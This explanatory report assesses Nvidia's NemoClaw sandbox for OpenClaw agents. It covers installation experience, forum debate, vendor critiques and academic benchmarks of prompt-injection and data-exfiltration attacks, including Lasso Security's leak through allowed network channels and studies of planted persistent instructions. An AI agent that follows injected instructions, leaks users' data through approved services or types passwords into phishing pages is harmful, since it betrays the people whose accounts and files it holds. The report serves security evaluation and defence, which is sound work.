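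Conway's practical and security complaints both stem from a trade-off that a better installer cannot remove. As installed, the assistant could reach almost nothing, which limited both what he could do with it and what an attacker could. Every service he approved to make it useful gave a hijacked agent another way to send data out.

### Other people who tried it

Other hands-on accounts mostly agree with Conway about the strengths and the nuisances, but give less detail. The account on mejba.me also admires NemoClaw for enforcing its rules outside the agent's reach, unlike tools that only add safety instructions to the model's prompt, which prompt injection routinely defeats. It describes installation on a fresh machine as "not exactly a one-click affair."

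The software company Better Stack also reviewed NemoClaw hands-on. According to a summary by the news aggregator AInauten, it found the security architecture solid but the setup rough and error-prone for newcomers. The summary should be read with some caution because it calls OpenClaw the "predecessor" of NemoClaw, when NemoClaw actually runs OpenClaw. AInauten itself worried that teams that struggle through setup may cut corners out of frustration. This is plausible because a NemoClaw user tired of blocked requests can approve everything in the queue at once.

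Collabnix's *Nemoclaw vs Openclaw* took a more useful approach than most, comparing the two programs by installing both and running the same demonstration workflow through each. This took a developer a weekend, though installing NemoClaw alone may take less time. The article gives OpenClaw's star count as more than 321,000, which dates it to roughly the second half of March, when NemoClaw was at most a few weeks old.

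Some of the difficulty would have existed without NemoClaw. *Setting up OpenClaw isn't as straightforward as the internet wants you to think* (Ahmed, 2026), published by Tom's Hardware, is about running plain OpenClaw with a local model on modest hardware. The DGX Spark owner whose NemoClaw script quit had 128 GB of memory and had found plain OpenClaw easy, since Ollama could launch it with one short command. Within a few queries, however, the conversation had grown to more than 600,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), far over the limit of 128,000, a problem that a sandbox neither causes nor fixes.

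These testers were mostly enthusiasts or professionals who chose to write about a new product from a famous company. Skilled reviewers should find installation easier, so their agreement is decent evidence that the early setup was awkward even for experienced people. It is weaker evidence about the software in the autumn, because all the trials that can be dated took place in the first few weeks and Nvidia has changed the setup a good deal since.

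### How far "one command" held true

In October, DGX Spark owners came closest to the promised installation. After running the command, they could accept the software notice, press Enter to keep the suggested inference setup and press Enter again to accept the Express settings, although the installer might still ask for an administrator password. The installer could also offer Express setup on qualifying DGX Stations and on Windows under WSL. People with Macs or ordinary Linux machines, and anyone who declined Express, answered about ten prompts, from the choice of agent to the network policy. On Linux with Docker and a cloud account, this was an ordinary installation for a developer tool, but Mac and Windows users had to prepare their machines first.

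Downloading the model can take longer than the rest of the setup. Nvidia estimates 30 to 60 minutes for a first full installation. For one DGX Spark walkthrough, it allows 20 to 30 minutes of active setup plus 15 to 30 minutes to download a model of about 87 GB. That download time assumes a connection of roughly 400 to 800 megabits a second. At 100 megabits a second, the download would take nearly two hours. On the larger DGX Station, the Express setup downloads about 352 GB, which would take close to eight hours at the same speed. Nvidia warns that the site hosting the files may cut off users who have not signed in.

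The command also delivers less than many users of an "always-on assistant" would expect. It produces an agent that can chat and download software packages. The user has to create a bot and supply its token before the agent can answer in Telegram, and web search requires a key from a search company. Access to anything else on the internet requires another rule in the network policy. These steps take time, and the user has to judge what each service might expose.

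Nvidia's October quickstart offers another route for people who cannot use a terminal. It opens with a long prompt to paste into a coding agent such as Claude Code or Codex, which then asks one question at a time and runs the installation. The prompt requires the agent to ask before installing anything, never to request passwords in the chat, and to explain that access to Docker can change files on the computer before it asks to run Docker commands outside its own sandbox. Newcomers who install NemoClaw this way have to trust the coding agent with Docker access in order to set up restrictions on a different agent.

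## What developers argued in public forums

On 18 March 2026, two days after the launch, the user hmokiguess posted a link to NemoClaw's GitHub page on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. Within four hours the post had 152 upvotes and 113 comments. Many of the comments were hostile, though more often to OpenClaw than to what Nvidia had built around it. Several commenters ran OpenClaw, but nobody described running NemoClaw, so the commenters were mostly arguing from Nvidia's project page.

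The mirror site frontpage has a copy of the discussion after about two hours, showing 57 comments from 48 accounts. Seventeen of the comments belong to a digression about whether young programmers now outdo experienced ones, which began when someone praised the project as the work of a person "early in their career" and others could not tell who that was. A few commenters were also advertising their own agent products. The thread therefore records the first reactions of several dozen technically confident people who cared enough to write. It does not show how common their views were among developers, let alone among the corporate security teams Nvidia hoped to win over.

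### The access objection

Hacker News hides the scores of individual comments but uses them to rank the discussion. The top comment after four hours had risen quickly, since it was absent from a copy of the thread saved at two hours. It compared sandboxing OpenClaw to giving a dog important papers and then, fearing for their safety, shutting the dog in a crate "together with the documents". The commenter argued that an agent is useful because it can act through its owner's email, calendar and other accounts, but that it can cause chaos through those same accounts even if the computer is sandboxed.

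Others in the thread made the same argument more strongly. One compared sandboxing work to protecting the Titanic's engine room from flooding, and expected that a state-backed attacker with a new kind of prompt injection would get past any amount of isolation. Another said they would want to check what went out in their name even if a trusted secretary of ten years had sent it, and saw no reason to give a less reliable program more freedom.

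Nvidia's advice to visitors at its own conference fits this view. In its guide to Build-A-Claw, a demonstration at GTC, the company told people to use a fresh device or virtual machine with no personal data, confidential information or sensitive credentials. Some of that is ordinary legal caution about an experimental demo, but an assistant set up that way cannot manage anyone's email.

The objection is correct about any account that the agent can both read and change. If the user lets it send and delete email, OpenShell cannot distinguish a helpful deletion from a disastrous one. But the crate comparison fits an ordinary container better than NemoClaw, which also restricts what the agent does over the network. If a service uses different request types for reading and deleting, a user could let the agent read but not delete.

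The comparison also leaves out the kind of attack that OpenClaw users had already suffered by March. The ClawHavoc malware stole from the computer itself, and it would have much less to steal inside a sandbox.

Nvidia wrote in its GTC blog post about OpenShell that a long-running agent needs safety, capability and autonomy, but that existing approaches reliably provide only two of them. An agent that must ask permission for everything needs constant supervision, and one without the necessary tools cannot finish the job. Nvidia presented OpenShell as the way to have all three. The doubters on Hacker News thought users still had to choose among them, and one wrote that "secure Claw-agents are only barely useful".

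A commenter on Product Hunt, a site where companies present new products, had run into the same tension when building with AI. The commenter asked whether NemoClaw used fixed rules or could watch the agent and distinguish a risky action that the user intended from one that was simply wrong. NemoClaw mostly uses fixed rules, with a person approving exceptions, and leaves the user to judge intent.

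### Separate accounts, narrow permissions and copies

The replies to the dog comparison accepted that access was the problem and disputed how much of it an agent needs.

One commenter said some Gmail users create a new Google account for the agent, automatically forward their email to it and share their calendar with it. The agent sends any messages from its own address. It can create an appointment and invite the owner, but it cannot change or delete appointments the owner has made. Another commenter pointed out that this arrangement has long existed on computers as "user accounts", and that people should treat an assistant as one more user. The first commenter doubted that the method was worth the trouble. A harsher critic compared the method to hiring a second maid to watch a first one who steals.

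A separate email account for the agent protects the owner's mailbox from deletion and stops the agent from writing under the owner's address. It does little for privacy, because the forwarding rule puts the owner's incoming mail in an account the agent controls. An agent that obeys a malicious email could still leak the rest, which may include password-reset messages unless the owner filters them out.

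Other users favored limiting an agent's permissions to what a particular job requires. One would let an agent keep an online service running with access to selected data, permission to propose code changes and perhaps permission to restart the service. This commenter called the claim that OpenClaw is useful only with access to everything "a straw man". Another accepted the risk of any access a task required, but not of access that brought no benefit, and had written Stavrobot, an alternative to OpenClaw, on that principle.

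NemoClaw helps most with this approach because its network policy starts from a short list of addresses, and each addition has to be deliberate. But people tend to relax restrictions that become a nuisance. When someone extended the crate joke by leaving the fine china safely in a cupboard, the response was that some owners forget to close the crate, or tie a string from the china to something inside it "because it seemed handy at the time". One OpenClaw user had done much the same. They ran the agent in a fairly well-protected virtual machine, but found the protection inconvenient and relaxed it so that programs inside could see other devices on the home network.

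Someone writing for the company Housecat, possibly a founder, proposed putting the limits at the connection to each account. Housecat's product gives the agent no direct keys. All requests go through a central service that can, for example, let the agent write drafts but leave sending to a person, cap it at five messages a day, or make deletions reversible. The proposal was an advertisement, but it answers the top comment more directly than a sandbox does, because it controls what the agent can do with the email. It depends on Housecat supporting each service and on the user trusting another intermediary with their accounts.

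The shortest reply was to run the agent in the sandbox with a copy of the documents. This works well against accidental destruction but not against a leak, because a thief can use a copy as well as the original.

How much these replies matter depends on what people want from an agent. One commenter, BeetleB, had asked OpenClaw by voice to watch a school's website for activities starting in March or April, and liked being able to do this while buying groceries. Critics answered that a short script on a timer could do it without the security risk. BeetleB replied that nobody writes a script for every small task, but admitted that the agent was unreliable and often sent false alerts. Another user, phil21, kept an agent on a small computer at home to control holiday lights and set up monitoring dashboards. The agent had no access to personal email or to the backups phil21 would use if it broke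 something.

Neither of them needed to give the agent much private information. By contrast, ttsalami worked for two companies, had a growing side project and ADHD, and wanted an assistant that would read work tickets, project email and unanswered messages from friends and say what to do next. "The russian roulette part" had so far put ttsalami off. These are only three people, but their cases suggest that the access objection is a strong argument against relying on a sandbox for a full personal assistant, and a weak one when the agent only does household chores or runs experiments on a spare machine.

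### OpenShell's gateway and the keys inside the sandbox

Even sceptics liked some of the network controls. In an early reply to the dog comparison, one commenter said that the top comment had overlooked OpenShell's gateway, which can block outgoing requests that break the user's rules. "OpenShell is the gem here indeed," another commenter answered, praising its ability to decrypt web traffic for inspection and its use of a policy engine, which checks each action against the rules.

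The same commenter then found a fault in how OpenShell supplied credentials. According to Nvidia's documentation, credentials never reached the sandbox's file system because OpenShell supplied them as environment variables when the agent started. An environment variable is a value that the operating system hands to a running program. This keeps a password out of files, but the agent can still read it, so a hijacked agent can send it to someone else.

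The commenter recommended "surrogate credentials", which the open-source project Airut uses. The agent holds only a placeholder key, and a proxy outside the sandbox replaces it with the real one when a request goes to an approved service.

Nvidia's October documentation describes this arrangement for cloud models. By June, NemoClaw was also filtering out sensitive environment variables from the host computer, according to Nvidia's comparison of it with the plain OpenShell sandbox. Both measures address the weakness the commenter described, but nothing connects them to the comment. The idea is well known among people who build such proxies, and OpenShell's developers could easily have had it themselves.

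Others doubted that anyone needed Nvidia for the sandbox. One wrote that an ordinary Linux container took two seconds to set up, and another preferred NanoClaw's design. But people who had tried to run plain OpenClaw in Docker reported trouble. The user tucaz spent hours on it and gave up after failing to install what the plugins needed. Another person got it working but said the supplied instructions didn't work. These complaints are some of the best evidence in the thread for a packaged sandbox, and they came from people who were not defending NemoClaw.

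### The route to Nvidia's cloud

In the first comment in the two-hour copy, frenchie4111 noted that, according to the project page, OpenShell intercepts every model request and "routes it to the NVIDIA cloud provider". Nvidia seemed to frenchie4111 to be trying to become the default seller of computing power for the easiest way to install OpenClaw. One reply was a text-editing command that replaces the word "revenue" with "data", apparently to suggest that Nvidia was after data instead. Another commenter suspected that Nvidia wanted people to rent its processors instead of buying a Mac mini, and another distrusted any agent "that's always reporting home".

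The complaint described the default correctly. As of 25 March, the project page listed one provider, Nvidia's cloud, and one model, the 120-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Super, and setup asked for an Nvidia account key. The launch-week installer downloaded a local model on computers with an Nvidia graphics card, but the project page called local inference "experimental", and its example of a finished installation used the cloud. This was hard to reconcile with Nvidia's GTC blog post, which promised a router that would keep sensitive material on the user's device.

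More options became available over the following months. The table draws on the March project pages, Nvidia's June descriptions, an August playbook for Nvidia machines and the October quickstart.

| Date (2026) | Usual destination of model requests | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March | Nvidia's cloud | Ollama and vLLM, both experimental |
| 31 March | Nvidia's cloud, now called "NVIDIA Endpoint" | Ollama and vLLM, both experimental |
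| 12 June | Nvidia's Nemotron models, in its cloud or on the user's machine | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or another local model |
| August, for Nvidia machines | vLLM on the user's own hardware | – |
| October | The user chooses during setup | Up to nine options, including Nvidia's cloud |

The 31 March page renamed the service but kept the same model and the same source for the key, so prompts still went to the same place. By 1 May, the walkthrough *Exploring NemoClaw* (2026) presented the software as a way to run an assistant on a backend of the user's choice, which could be Ollama, another local program called llama.cpp, or a cloud service. Nvidia still favoured its own models. In June it advertised "pre-configured routing" to Nemotron, while *What Is the Easiest Way to Run an Always-On OpenClaw Assistant* (2026) listed competitors' models as options.

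Part of the suspicion came from treating two design choices as one. Intercepting model requests has a security purpose, because it lets OpenShell hold the account key and stops the agent from switching to a service the user has not approved. Sending them to Nvidia was a separate choice with an obvious commercial benefit. Nvidia could have intercepted requests and offered other destinations from the start, instead of adding them later.

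Nobody in the thread produced evidence that Nvidia mishandled users' prompts. In March, users who wanted to keep their prompts on their own hardware had to rely on a feature that Nvidia considered unfinished.

### The two-day commit history

Another commenter looked through NemoClaw's commits and concluded that, unless Nvidia had falsified the timestamps, it started writing the code on Saturday, 14 March, about two days before the launch. The early commits referred to design documents, so some planning had come first.

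One commenter called this naive, saying that companies develop software privately and copy it to a public page when it is ready. Others answered that the commits showed the program growing step by step, which a single transfer of finished code would not. They guessed that NemoClaw had begun as an internal hackathon project, and argued that its appearance on Nvidia's GitHub account did not prove long preparation because the account had more than 700 repositories. Someone replied, "Sorry to be the one to inform you that we edit history in git," and pointed out that the press had been reporting on NemoClaw before launch.

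That reminder was correct. Ars Technica relayed news on 11 March of Nvidia's talks with possible partners, and Engadget's *NVIDIA is reportedly working on its own open-source AI agent platform* also covered the plan before the launch. The doubter found an early report too, but drew the opposite conclusion, that Nvidia had promoted the software before anyone had started writing it. News of a sales pitch is evidence that Nvidia had a plan, but not that it had code.

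The commit history doesn't prove when work began either. Git, the program that records the changes, takes each change's date from the computer of whoever made it, and developers can reorder, combine or re-date changes before publishing them. But a company hiding earlier work would more commonly merge everything into one large first commit than invent a plausible series of small ones. The small commits therefore make a real start on 14 March somewhat more likely, at least for the public version, though Nvidia could have rewritten an earlier prototype that weekend.

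Even if the doubter was right, the finding would apply only to NemoClaw's own packaging. OpenShell is a separate program with its own history, which nobody in the exchange examined. New packaging code would help explain the installation faults users met in the first weeks, but it would be weak evidence about the quality of the sandbox.

### From "safely" to "more safely"

Nvidia promised that NemoClaw would run OpenClaw assistants "safely". One commenter called this "pretty misleading", arguing that the serious danger lay in credentials for services such as Slack and email. By 31 March, the wording on the project page had changed to "more safely".

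No available source gives a reason for the edit. The timing suggests that Nvidia was responding to critics, but an employee may simply have been matching the project page to the company's other announcements. Nvidia's GTC blog post had "More Safely" in its title, and its announcement on the developer forum used the same phrase. Unless Nvidia later changed those texts too, they already had the cautious wording at launch, and the project page was the exception.

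The copies from 25 and 31 March are ten commits apart. At the pace of the first nine days, ten commits took less than half a day, so the change probably came in a single revision around 25 March or soon after. The revision also removed a warning that setup might need manual workarounds on some platforms, and the short description beside the code still offered to run OpenClaw "securely", so Nvidia did not consistently soften its claims. Later material, including an Nvidia playbook from August and the NemoClaw product page, uses the comparative "more safely".

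### What OpenClaw's developers said

Peter Steinberger, OpenClaw's creator, supported NemoClaw from the start. In a launch statement that TechNode Global printed, he said that his project and Nvidia were "building the claws and guardrails that let anyone create powerful, secure AI assistants". He was not a neutral judge. *Nvidia NemoClaw promises to run OpenClaw agents securely* (2026) reports that Nvidia had consulted him while building NemoClaw. Quartz noted that he had also just joined OpenAI, which sells the kind of model that OpenClaw needs.

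A post in an online community for OpenClaw users, *NemoClaw is not an OpenClaw killer. It's an enterprise wrapper around OpenClaw*, took a similar view. It told members that NemoClaw was not a clone and that they would still be using OpenClaw, but in a more restricted environment meant for teams. This was a useful correction to the confused reports that circulated before launch.

Steinberger later nearly conceded the access objection. In *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public*, from about May, he wrote that "nothing that can run tools, hold credentials and install plugins is safe by default". He credited Nvidia with early help through NemoClaw and OpenShell, and argued that open development had made OpenClaw safer faster. He also wrote that companies were running OpenClaw in production and helping to secure it. That may be true of some, but Lin wrote on the same blog in September that most IT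 departments banned such agents, which suggests that such companies were a minority.

*Where OpenClaw Security Is Heading*, OpenClaw's security roadmap, answered the critics more fully. It accepted that concern about a program able to read files, run commands and install plugins "is fair", but argued that "powerful does not have to mean blind, unbounded, or impossible to audit". It separated protections already in place from those still in development or research, and one of its first topics was limiting which files OpenClaw can access.

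OpenClaw's developers were adding their own restraints inside the agent as well as accepting Nvidia's around it. The project later announced on its blog an optional mode for approving commands on the host computer. In this mode, fixed rules run first, an additional review handles low-risk commands that the rules do not cover, and people remain involved. Nvidia had warned in its launch post against depending on such controls, arguing that an agent whose guardrails run in its own process is policing itself. The two approaches can work together. A check inside OpenClaw can take account of the task behind a command, which OpenShell has no information about, while a hijacked agent should find it harder to switch off a check that runs outside it.

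OpenClaw and Nvidia also worked together outside NemoClaw. They introduced a "Skill Card" for every add-on on ClawHub, listing its function and origin, and a scanner called SkillSpector that looks for hidden instructions. These measures protect people who never install NemoClaw, and they deal with malicious add-ons before an agent or its owner runs one.

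## Security researchers on what the sandbox can and cannot stop

Security researchers had a higher opinion of NemoClaw's basic design than most programmers on Hacker News, though their main criticism was similar. Many of these reviewers worked for companies that sell AI security products, so they had a commercial reason to point out gaps. University groups also tested it, in two cases with co-authors from Nvidia.

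### What they credited

Reviewers liked that OpenShell blocks every outside address not listed in the network policy, and that the Linux kernel enforces the limits on files and privileges regardless of the model's output. They also liked that a separate program holds the rules, so the agent cannot edit them. Oliver Simonnet, lead security researcher at CultureAI, which offers AI risk assessments, stressed this separation in *The Limits of Agentic AI Security* and called NemoClaw "a real step forward". Backslash Security, another vendor, wrote that NemoClaw reduces the damage from many attacks.

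Noy Pearl of Lasso Security tried to get data out of OpenShell's sandbox. In *Thinking Outside The Box* (2026), Pearl called its isolation robust and found that it enforced its network rules correctly. This was the most useful praise because Pearl tested the running software, while a reviewer working from documentation can only judge the design. The result is evidence that the software followed its policy, at least in the early alpha version that Lasso tested.

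Some of the praise overstated NemoClaw's protections. Simonnet credited it with a router that removes personal information before a request goes to a cloud model, but Nvidia's architecture overview describes no such filter. Simonnet also listed "intent verification" among NemoClaw's controls, but described this as checking each planned action against the policy. That check establishes whether the agent has permission to act, not whether the user wanted the action.

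### Permission and purpose

Any useful agent needs some outside connections. OpenShell's rules cover where data goes and which program sends it, but not why it is sent. If an agent follows an attacker's instructions using only approved programs and services, OpenShell lets the misuse through because it looks like normal work.

Defenders of the design can argue that a sandbox is meant to limit damage, not to detect the agent's intent. That argument holds for the computer outside the sandbox. A hijacked agent in NemoClaw should reach only the files in the sandbox and the approved services, which is far less than it could reach without a sandbox. OpenShell enforces this limit without any information about what the agent is trying to do.

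The answer is weaker for the files and accounts that the user gives the agent, as the critics on Hacker News had argued. It also wrongly assumes that software must judge an agent's intent to restrict approved channels. OpenShell's read-only rules for some sites don't require that judgment, and neither would scanning outgoing messages for passwords or asking a person to approve each upload.

Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, set out what complete protection would involve. They compare an agent to a compiler, the program that turns source code into instructions a machine can run. A correct compiler preserves the meaning of the source code, and by analogy a secure agent should carry out what its user meant. They divide this into four conditions:

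- Instruction integrity: every action goes back to an instruction from the user, not to text that the agent happened to read.
- Data flow integrity: the system marks sensitive data when the agent reads it and stops that data from reaching unauthorized destinations.
- Judgment integrity: irrelevant material cannot change the agent's decisions.
- Tool integrity: each add-on does only what it declares.

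The researchers express judgment integrity as J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d), where q is the user's request, d is the material the agent has to read, J is its decision, and δ is inserted text that should not change the correct answer. Their example is an agent that reviews a scientific paper and gives it a better mark because the text contains self-praise. A sandbox cannot prevent this, because the agent breaks no network rule and sends no data anywhere it should not.

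Qu and colleagues compare NemoClaw with other defences and find that none meets all four conditions, but they rate a research system called CaMeL as fully meeting the first two. CaMeL takes the sequence of actions from the user's request alone, so a malicious email that the agent reads later cannot add a step, and it tracks where data may go. Software can therefore enforce much of the user's intent. But CaMeL assumes that its tools are trustworthy, which would be a poor assumption about the add-ons on ClawHub.

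### The dispute between Lasso Security and Nvidia

Lasso published its research on 23 April 2026. Pearl reported that data could leave the sandbox through channels that the network policy allowed.

Lasso had first reported the finding to Nvidia's Vulnerability Disclosure Program. According to Pearl, Nvidia replied that the scenarios were outside the program's scope and that NemoClaw uses OpenShell "specifically for scenarios like the one described", to limit the impact of prompt injection. Pearl countered that NemoClaw had not limited the impact of Lasso's attacks and that a fixed list of permitted addresses does not show what an agent is trying to accomplish. Pearl also wanted vendors to be explicit about what their sandboxes do not protect against.

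Nvidia had the better case on the narrow question of scope, because a disclosure program mainly exists for software that fails to enforce its own rules, and Pearl agreed that OpenShell had enforced its rules. But Nvidia's explanation was awkward, because if the company built OpenShell for scenarios like this one, users could reasonably expect it to protect the data in the sandbox. In Lasso's tests it did not. Nvidia now warns in its documentation that data could leave through any allowed address, which is close to the openness Pearl asked for.

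Pearl's claim that NemoClaw failed to limit the impact is also too strong. The lost data Pearl described was all inside the sandbox. With plain OpenClaw, an attacker using the same method could also have searched the rest of the computer.

Lasso's test sandbox was not exactly what a new user would have had. Pearl disclosed four manual changes:

| Change | Pearl's reason |
|---|---|
| Allowed the address of OpenAI's service | OpenClaw could not otherwise use Lasso's own OpenAI account |
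| Named a permitted program in the Discord rule | The rule supplied with NemoClaw did not work |
| Corrected a program's location in the npm rule | The rule pointed to the wrong place |
| Installed GitHub's command-line program | The policy listed it, but the sandbox did not include it |

These changes do little to weaken the general finding. They fixed features that many users would want, and Pearl wrote that later versions had resolved three of the four problems and that a ticket was open for the fourth. A user of a later version could therefore have had a similar setup without changing anything by hand.

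Lasso gave OpenClaw its own account key, so the key was probably inside the sandbox, where an attacker could steal it. NemoClaw later added OpenAI to its standard setup, which keeps the key outside the sandbox. This should have removed one valuable secret from many sandboxes. Users can reduce the remaining exposure by choosing the "Restricted" network tier, keeping private files out of the sandbox and not approving services the agent does not need.

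Lasso sells AI security software, so it has a commercial interest in arguing that a sandbox cannot understand an agent's intent. Still, Pearl published enough detail for others to check the result, and in the reply Pearl quotes, Nvidia disputes how the result was classified but does not dispute the facts.

### CultureAI's four unsolved problems

Simonnet reached a similar conclusion in a critique for CultureAI, also from April, but reported no new test. Simonnet wrote that NemoClaw does not solve prompt injection, untrustworthy add-ons, account and password management, or bad judgement by the model.

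The most striking evidence concerns models' judgement, though it does not come from NemoClaw. Simonnet cites research by the password manager company 1Password, which tested eight models in 30 scenarios. Every model made critical failures in every run. Models that recognized phishing pages almost perfectly when asked directly still entered real passwords into them when working as agents. A sandbox may offer little protection against this if the user has approved web access, because agents also have legitimate reasons to type passwords into pages.

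Simonnet divides agent security into identity (the agent's accounts and keys), execution (the tools it can use to change things) and persistence (changes that last), and argues that NemoClaw covers only execution. This is slightly unfair, because OpenShell also protects the system's programs and the keys to cloud models. But the criticism holds for email accounts and for OpenClaw's configuration, which the agent can change by default.

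Simonnet proposes splitting the agent in two. One part, with very little authority, would read web pages and email. The other would carry out actions, and a person would approve any that change data or settings. This would address the problem of approved channels more directly than a longer list of network rules, because the part that read a malicious email would have no way to send anything out. However, a person would have to be available, which removes some of the appeal of an assistant that works overnight.

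### Adversa's risk rating

Adversa AI, which sells security testing for AI systems, gave numerical scores to many of the same concerns in *NVIDIA NemoClaw Agent Security Risks*. It rated NemoClaw's default settings on ten ways hostile material could reach or steer the agent, six measures of what a hijacked agent could then do, and five groups of defences. It also considered whether the evidence for each score came from independent checks, Nvidia's documents or inference from the design.

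Adversa's scores were 8.18 out of 10 for attack surface, 5.88 out of 10 for the damage an attacker could do, and 4 out of 15 for defences. The overall score was 4.32 out of 15, which Adversa labels "High", apparently meaning high risk.

| Defence | Score out of 3 | Adversa's main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Checks on incoming material | 0 | No detection of prompt injection |
| Isolation | 2 | Enforced limits on files, privileges and network access, but in alpha software |
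| Control over actions | 1 | A person approves new addresses, but not individual commands |
| Checks on outgoing material | 0 | No scan for passwords or private data |
| Monitoring | 1 | Log files, but no active alerts |

The scores fit Nvidia's description of the design. NemoClaw mainly provides isolation, so it scores best on that and badly on functions it does not attempt. However, the decimals in the headline figures suggest more precision than the method can support. Four of the ten entry points scored 5 out of a possible 4, and Adversa mentions an "adjusted ceiling" without explaining how it made the adjustment.

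Adversa's rating should not count as a second confirmation of Lasso's result, because Adversa does not report an attack of its own. It repeatedly cites "independent research" that demonstrated attacks on NemoClaw, but one of its three research references is Pearl's post and the other two are news coverage of that post. The rest of its evidence consists of Nvidia's documentation, GitHub issues and two coding flaws that Nvidia had already patched.

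Under a test known as the "lethal trifecta", an agent is especially dangerous when it reads material from strangers, has access to private data and can communicate with the outside world. Adversa AI found all three in NemoClaw's default configuration. An agent with only two is much safer, and a user can remove one by, for example, keeping private data out of a sandbox in which the agent browses the web.

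Adversa also recommends scanning outgoing messages, making approvals expire, and blocking outgoing data that looks encoded. The last measure would catch some thefts but would probably interfere with normal work, since compressed and encrypted files look much like encoded data.

### The evaluation of six OpenClaw-type agents

The academic studies measured how often attacks succeeded rather than scoring the design. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) ran 205 test cases against OpenClaw and five products that Chinese companies had based on it, but did not test NemoClaw. The cases covered 13 categories of attack adapted from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of intruders' methods, and ranged from reconnaissance (gathering information about a system) to theft and destruction of data.

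| Agent | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| MaxClaw | 16% |
| OpenClaw | 19% |
| ArkClaw | 30% |
| KimiClaw | 41% |
| AutoClaw | 50% |
| QClaw | 55% |

The table does not rank the products fairly, because they ran different language models. OpenClaw's 19% comes from a test with GPT-5.4 mini. With Kimi K2.5, 50 of the 205 attacks on OpenClaw succeeded (about 24%), while 84 attacks succeeded against KimiClaw, which used the same model. That comparison is better evidence that the software around a model can make a large difference.

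Reconnaissance and the related category of discovery were the most common weaknesses, with average attack success rates above 65%. Requests to list network settings, accounts or files are sometimes routine diagnostic work, and the agents often treated them that way.

NemoClaw runs OpenClaw, so with the same model it would probably act on many of the same requests. But a command that lists files or network settings would mostly return information about the sandbox, and an attempt to connect to another computer on the user's network would fail unless the policy allowed it. A success rate that counts the requests the agent carries out could therefore stay about the same while the harm to the user's computer fell.

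QClaw's result shows that the label "sandbox" does not guarantee protection. Wang and colleagues describe QClaw as running inside a security sandbox made by Tencent, yet it had the highest overall rate, and 80% of the attempts to send data out succeeded. These figures cannot serve as an estimate for NemoClaw, because QClaw ran a different model from OpenClaw and its sandbox is not OpenShell.

### Academic tests of NemoClaw itself

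Three other groups did test NemoClaw, and they found it anywhere from slightly worse than OpenClaw to moderately better. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) published *ClawSafety* in April. They built 120 test cases around five kinds of professional work, including finance, healthcare and law. In each case, an agent worked through a conversation of up to 64 turns and encountered hostile content in an add-on's instructions, an email or a web page. With the model Claude Sonnet 4.6, attacks succeeded in 40.0% of cases on OpenClaw and 45.8% on NemoClaw.

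This does not show that NemoClaw made the agent less safe. The difference is about seven cases in 120, which could easily be chance. The two figures also may not be directly comparable, because the researchers probably calculated them differently. Each type of hostile content had 40 cases, and OpenClaw's rates correspond to whole numbers of cases out of 40, but NemoClaw's rates, such as 58.3% for email, do not.

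In June, Niu, Qu and colleagues ran a larger test with 406 tasks and five models (*Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*, 2026). They planted fake passwords and keys in the agent's files and checked whether these appeared in places such as its replies, outgoing messages, memory or logs. They also tested whether hostile instructions survived a restart and whether a document could override the user's request. On average, attacks succeeded 53.5% of the time on OpenClaw and 51.7% on NemoClaw. The researchers concluded that coarse sandboxing without checks on each operation "contributes little".

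The choice of model mattered far more. On NemoClaw the rate was 20.2% with Claude Opus 4.6 and 69.7% with GPT-5.4. Attacks using a malicious plugin that runs as ordinary code, without going through the model, succeeded every time on both OpenClaw and NemoClaw. They never succeeded on SeClaw, a more restricted version of OpenClaw, because it does not load that kind of plugin.

The test gave NemoClaw's network policy little chance to help. For safety, Niu and colleagues replaced Google's services with a local program that recorded what the agent tried to send, so this traffic never reached a network boundary where OpenShell could have blocked it. On the data-leak tasks, the average success rate was 42.6% on both OpenClaw and NemoClaw. The test also counted some leaks in which the data stayed in the agent's own logs. The researchers describe NemoClaw only as separating the gateway and tool processes,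 and do not mention its network policy.

Wei and colleagues also intercepted all outside actions. Both studies are good evidence that NemoClaw does not make the model much harder to fool. Neither measured how much of the user's computer a fooled agent could reach, which is what NemoClaw is mainly supposed to limit. Both studies probably tested very early versions. The version numbers they give, 0.1.0 and 2026.3.11, do not match Nvidia's numbered releases, and the second looks like an OpenClaw version number.

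Li, Hu and colleagues reported the most favourable results, in *AutoRedClaw* (October 2026). They used a language model to generate attacks and the fake files and websites needed to run them, then selected 330 cases. Half of the main tests measured whether outside material could plant hostile instructions in files that the agent reloads in later sessions. The other half started with those instructions already in place and measured whether the agent acted on them.

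The published averages include Gemini 3.1 Pro for OpenClaw but not for NemoClaw, because a technical conflict prevented that test. The table therefore averages only the three models that ran on all four programs: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. "Tasks completed" is the share of cases in which the agent finished the user's legitimate task.

| Software | Planting succeeded | Tasks completed | Planted instructions worked | Tasks completed |
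|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 69% | 77% | 68% | 71% |
| NemoClaw | 56% | 74% | 51% | 54% |
| ZeroClaw | 31% | 70% | 34% | 58% |
| SeClaw | 12% | 48% | 10% | 47% |

NemoClaw reduced the success of both kinds of attack, but in the second kind the agent also completed far fewer legitimate tasks, so part of the gain may come from the agent doing less overall. The benefit also varied greatly by model. The success rate of planted instructions fell from 45% on OpenClaw to 20% on NemoClaw with GPT-5.4, but only from 69% to 68% with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

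Li and colleagues' results probably exaggerate OpenClaw's weakness, because they kept attacks that had already worked in a trial against OpenClaw with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Any other agent would tend to look somewhat better on attacks selected this way. But that bias should help ZeroClaw and SeClaw as much as NemoClaw, so it does not explain why ZeroClaw, another security-focused agent, resisted considerably more attacks than NemoClaw while completing about as many tasks.

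## Vulnerabilities found in NemoClaw and OpenShell

Lasso Security's attacks worked even though OpenShell was enforcing its rules correctly. Nvidia has separately acknowledged faults that could let an attacker break those rules or take over software around the sandbox. By the end of August 2026 it had published 20 CVEs for NemoClaw and OpenShell, two in April and 18 in a single bulletin on 25 August.

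### The first two CVEs

Nvidia published the first two vulnerabilities on 28 April, six weeks after the launch. Some accounts date them to May, when several databases and one government republished them.

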